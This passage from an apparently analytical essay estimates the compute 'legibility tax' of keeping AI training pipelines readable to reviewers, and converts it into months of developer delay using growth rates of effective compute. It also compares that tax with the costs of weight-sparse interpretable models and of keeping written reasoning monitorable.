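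| Rephrased text tax | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Overlap between components | Complete to none | 1.8 to 3.1 |
| Scaling exponent with filtered text | 5% worse to 5% better | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| Optimizer tax | 1.0 to 1.1 | 2.2 to 2.4 |

The choice of ability matters most because learned filters help far more with exam questions than with common sense. The 7.9 multiplier is for Apple's BETR filter on MMLU. It is an upper limit because nobody has tried hard to write rules that select exam-like text.

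The next row is the readability rule, which a regulator can choose, whereas the rows below it depend on facts that only experiments can settle. Allowing a published linear classifier and checked paraphrases removes almost all of the extra compute that readability adds to pretraining.

More work on optimizers would barely change the estimate.

### Adding post-training

Post-training enters the total in proportion to its share of the compute. If reinforcement learning takes 10% of the compute in the unrestricted pipeline and programs check all the answers, the whole-pipeline tax is

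0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.1

If reinforcement learning takes 60% of the compute, the tax falls to 1.5, because that stage is already readable. The trend towards more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code therefore reduces the relative increase in compute that a readability rule requires.

Open-ended answers could reverse this. Suppose a tenth of the compute goes to training against a reward model, and the readable replacement needs ten times as much, a factor invented here because no one has measured it. The tax would be 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 10, or about 3.0. Until someone measures that factor, an estimate should give the pretraining tax as a number and state separately that the effect on open-ended answers is unknown.

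### Costs measured for interpretable models

Published compute figures for interpretable models are sometimes far higher than these totals, but they apply to a different kind of readability. The clearest comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each AdamW step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

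With so few connections, people can sometimes trace how the model does a simple task. One model used a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One part detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another records whether it was single or double, and an attention step copies that record to the place where the string ends. Across 20 such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one by one.

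Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. Some of the extra compute comes from problems they hope to fix, such as neurons that stop working during training. But they don't expect models with zeros scattered through their weights to ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way.

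That factor measures how much more compute it takes to produce a readable finished model, which the legibility tax does not include. The update rule in these experiments was AdamW plus a step that zeroes small weights, and a person can follow both. Such a pipeline could have a legibility tax of 1 and still take 1,000 times the compute of one that produces an ordinary model, so 100 or 1,000 would be the wrong upper limit for the legibility tax.

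The "monitorability tax" is a separate quantity, the performance or compute that a developer gives up so that people can follow what a model is doing from its written reasoning. The evidence on its size is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds only a weak and variable relationship between capability and monitorability. In one 4-billion-weight model, capability and monitorability moved in opposite directions on mathematics but together on code. A smaller model became highly monitorable after training on instruction-following data but lost substantial performance. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026), which proposes dividing a model into separate modules, cites other work that puts the tax for similar approaches at only a few percentage points.

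Monitoring can reveal what a finished model is doing, whether people or AI systems built its training data, but it doesn't show reviewers why a learned filter kept one page and discarded another. A developer might want both kinds of readability and would then have to pay for both.

### From a compute multiplier to months

Developers' resources grow quickly, so a developer that needs more compute can get it by waiting. Epoch AI uses "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a pipeline with a constant tax reaches any given performance later by

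delay in months = 12 × ln(tax) / ln(g)

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts g at around 15. It doesn't split that figure, but one common estimate of software progress is 3 times a year, which leaves a factor of 5 for growth in training compute. With g = 15, a tax of 2 means a delay of 12 × 0.69 / 2.71, or about 3 months. If only training compute grew, the same tax would mean a delay of about 5 months.

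The table applies four growth rates, each of which assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Software progress per year | Effective compute per year | Tax 1.8 (lenient, high) | Tax 2.2 (strict, middle) | Tax 3.1 (strict, no overlap) | Tax 10 (strict, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 4.4 months | 5.9 months | 8.4 months | 17 months |
| 1.3 times | 6.5 times | 3.8 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 15 |
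| 3 times | 15 times | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 10 times | 50 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 7 |

For the strict middle estimate, the delay is about 2 to 6 months. The delay grows with the logarithm of the tax, so even a large tax causes only a moderate delay. Raising the tax from 2.2 to 10 multiplies the compute by 4.5 but the delay by less than 3.

Instead of waiting, a developer with a fixed number of chips could train for longer. A tax of 2.2 would stretch a 90-day run to 198 days, which is also a delay of about three and a half months. A developer with spare chips could spend more money to run them and avoid the delay entirely.

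A developer could also accept a weaker model. On the capability index from Ho and colleagues, a tax of 2.2 lowers the score by about 0.13, slightly less than the gap of 0.14 between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 of one another, so a leading developer that adopted a strictly readable pipeline might have dropped a few places but would probably have stayed in that group. Redwood Research guesses, with large error bars, that ten times the effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation of human ability within a profession. By that measure, a tax of 2.2 would lower a model's ability by about a third of a standard deviation.

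### How fast effective compute grows

Estimates of software progress vary widely. Epoch AI collects figures for pretraining whose ranges span about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gives 3 times a year, while the later capability index gives 6 by its main method and 20 by an alternative one. The author's best guess, including post-training, is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

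Much of this spread reflects a lack of data. A popular method is to choose a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Often only a handful of models can be compared, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

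The low estimate of 1.3 in the table comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer itself, have multiplied efficiency by less than 10 since 2018. It counts better data separately. The post checks its account against nanochat, which matched GPT-2 for $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 had cost seven years earlier. It attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to better use of the chips and 8 to better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The split is a guess that its author found plausible "at a glance".

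The post also warns about counting the same gain twice, which would make g too high. Suppose a company buys more chips. The chips have to exchange more data, so the share of their capacity that the company can use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, the company might call this an algorithmic gain of 1.5 times, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting it again.

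A more technical objection concerns the figure of 3 times a year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 study assumes every developer's methods are equally good in any given year. In simplified form, the study fits

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (years elapsed)

where L is the loss, D is the amount of training text and B is a constant. The estimated pace of progress is β_year / β. This works only if developers with unusually good methods don't also choose unusually large or small amounts of text.

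The quality of a company's methods may be correlated with how much text it has. If the companies with the most text also have the best engineers, the fit would attribute some of the engineers' gains to the text, making β too large and the estimated rate of progress too low. But a company with better methods might be able to lead with less text and see no reason to gather more, which would make β too small and the estimated rate too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between methods and text was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

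One piece of evidence suggests the estimate is too high. Controlled experiments that keep the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. The original study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data. Still, the Epoch AI post, whose author worked on that study, concedes that the criticism is potentially devastating.

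The objection matters less for the estimate of delay. The ninefold error applies to the exponential rate, so correcting it would lower software progress from 3 times a year to about 1.13 times. With compute growing fivefold a year, a tax of 2.2 would then mean a delay of 5.5 months instead of 3.5. As long as compute keeps growing at that rate and methods don't get worse, the delay can't exceed the 5.9 months in the first row of the table, however slow software progress is.

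The growth of compute matters more, and the factor of 5 is only 15 divided by 3. If compute grew threefold a year and methods did not improve, the delay would be 8.6 months.

The capability index provides a check that doesn't require separating compute from methods. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 points a year. At their average return on extra compute, that equals multiplying effective compute by about 26 a year, or by 16 to 98 using the returns of individual model families. With a factor of 26, a tax of 2.2 causes a delay of 2.9 months. This supports a delay of a few months, though it assumes that a point gained through better methods is worth the same as one gained through compute.

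### A constant lag and a growing one

If the tax stays the same, so does the lag. A readable pipeline with a tax of 2.2 would be about 3.5 months behind this year and still that far behind in five years, because both pipelines improve at the same rate.

If the tax grows by a factor of h each year, the readable pipeline improves more slowly, and the lag becomes

lag in months = 12 × ln(tax today) / (ln(g) − ln(h))

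A small difference in scaling exponents has a small effect. Suppose the unrestricted pipeline has a 5% better exponent and compute grows fivefold a year. The tax then grows by about 8% a year, and the lag rises from 3.6 months to 5.3 months over five years.

A difference in the pace of research would matter more. Suppose the unrestricted pipeline's methods improve by a factor of 3 each year and the readable pipeline's by only a factor of 2, so h is 1.5. The lag starts at 4.1 months and exceeds 10 months after three years. If h reached g, the readable pipeline would stop improving and never catch up with even today's unrestricted pipeline.

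This could happen gradually, even if no single component's tax looks alarming. If learned filters and model-written text produce most of the improvement in training data, a strict rule would bar a developer from what may be the fastest-improving methods in the field. The tax could also shrink if written rules improve faster than learned filters, so a regulator would need to measure it repeatedly.

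### When more compute can't close the gap

The formula assumes that a developer can make up for a weaker method by using more compute, which also means using more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a tax of 2.2 requires about 1.5 times as much text and a tax of 10 about 3.2 times as much.

For a run that would otherwise use 15 trillion tokens, those factors raise the total to 22 trillion and 47 trillion. The rule-filtered RefinedWeb pool has 24 trillion, so the larger run would go through it about twice, which should do little harm. For a run that would otherwise use 40 trillion tokens, a tax of 10 would mean more than five passes, and repetition starts to hurt language models after about four. The developer would then need more compute to make up for the repetition, so the real tax would be higher than 10. The usual remedy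 is to have a model rewrite the text already used, but a strict rule bans that.

Where the readable pipeline levels off at a worse result than the unrestricted one, the multiplier is undefined, and so is the delay.

### Time that the calculation leaves out

The compute estimate leaves out the time people need to read the pipeline. If reviewers needed two months to check each new pipeline before training could begin, the delay at the middle estimate would rise from 3.5 months to 5.5. Much of this review could overlap with other preparations, and after the first version, reviewers could read mainly the changes.

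Keeping the pipeline readable may also slow research. Developers test ideas in smaller training runs, and if each test needs 2.2 times the compute to reach the same performance, the same compute budget covers fewer than half as many tests. Developers would also have to write and maintain filtering rules by hand instead of training a classifier. Both effects would slow the readable pipeline's improvement, so its lag would grow rather than stay constant. Readability could recover some of that time by making faults easier to find, but no one has measured how much in a training pipeline.
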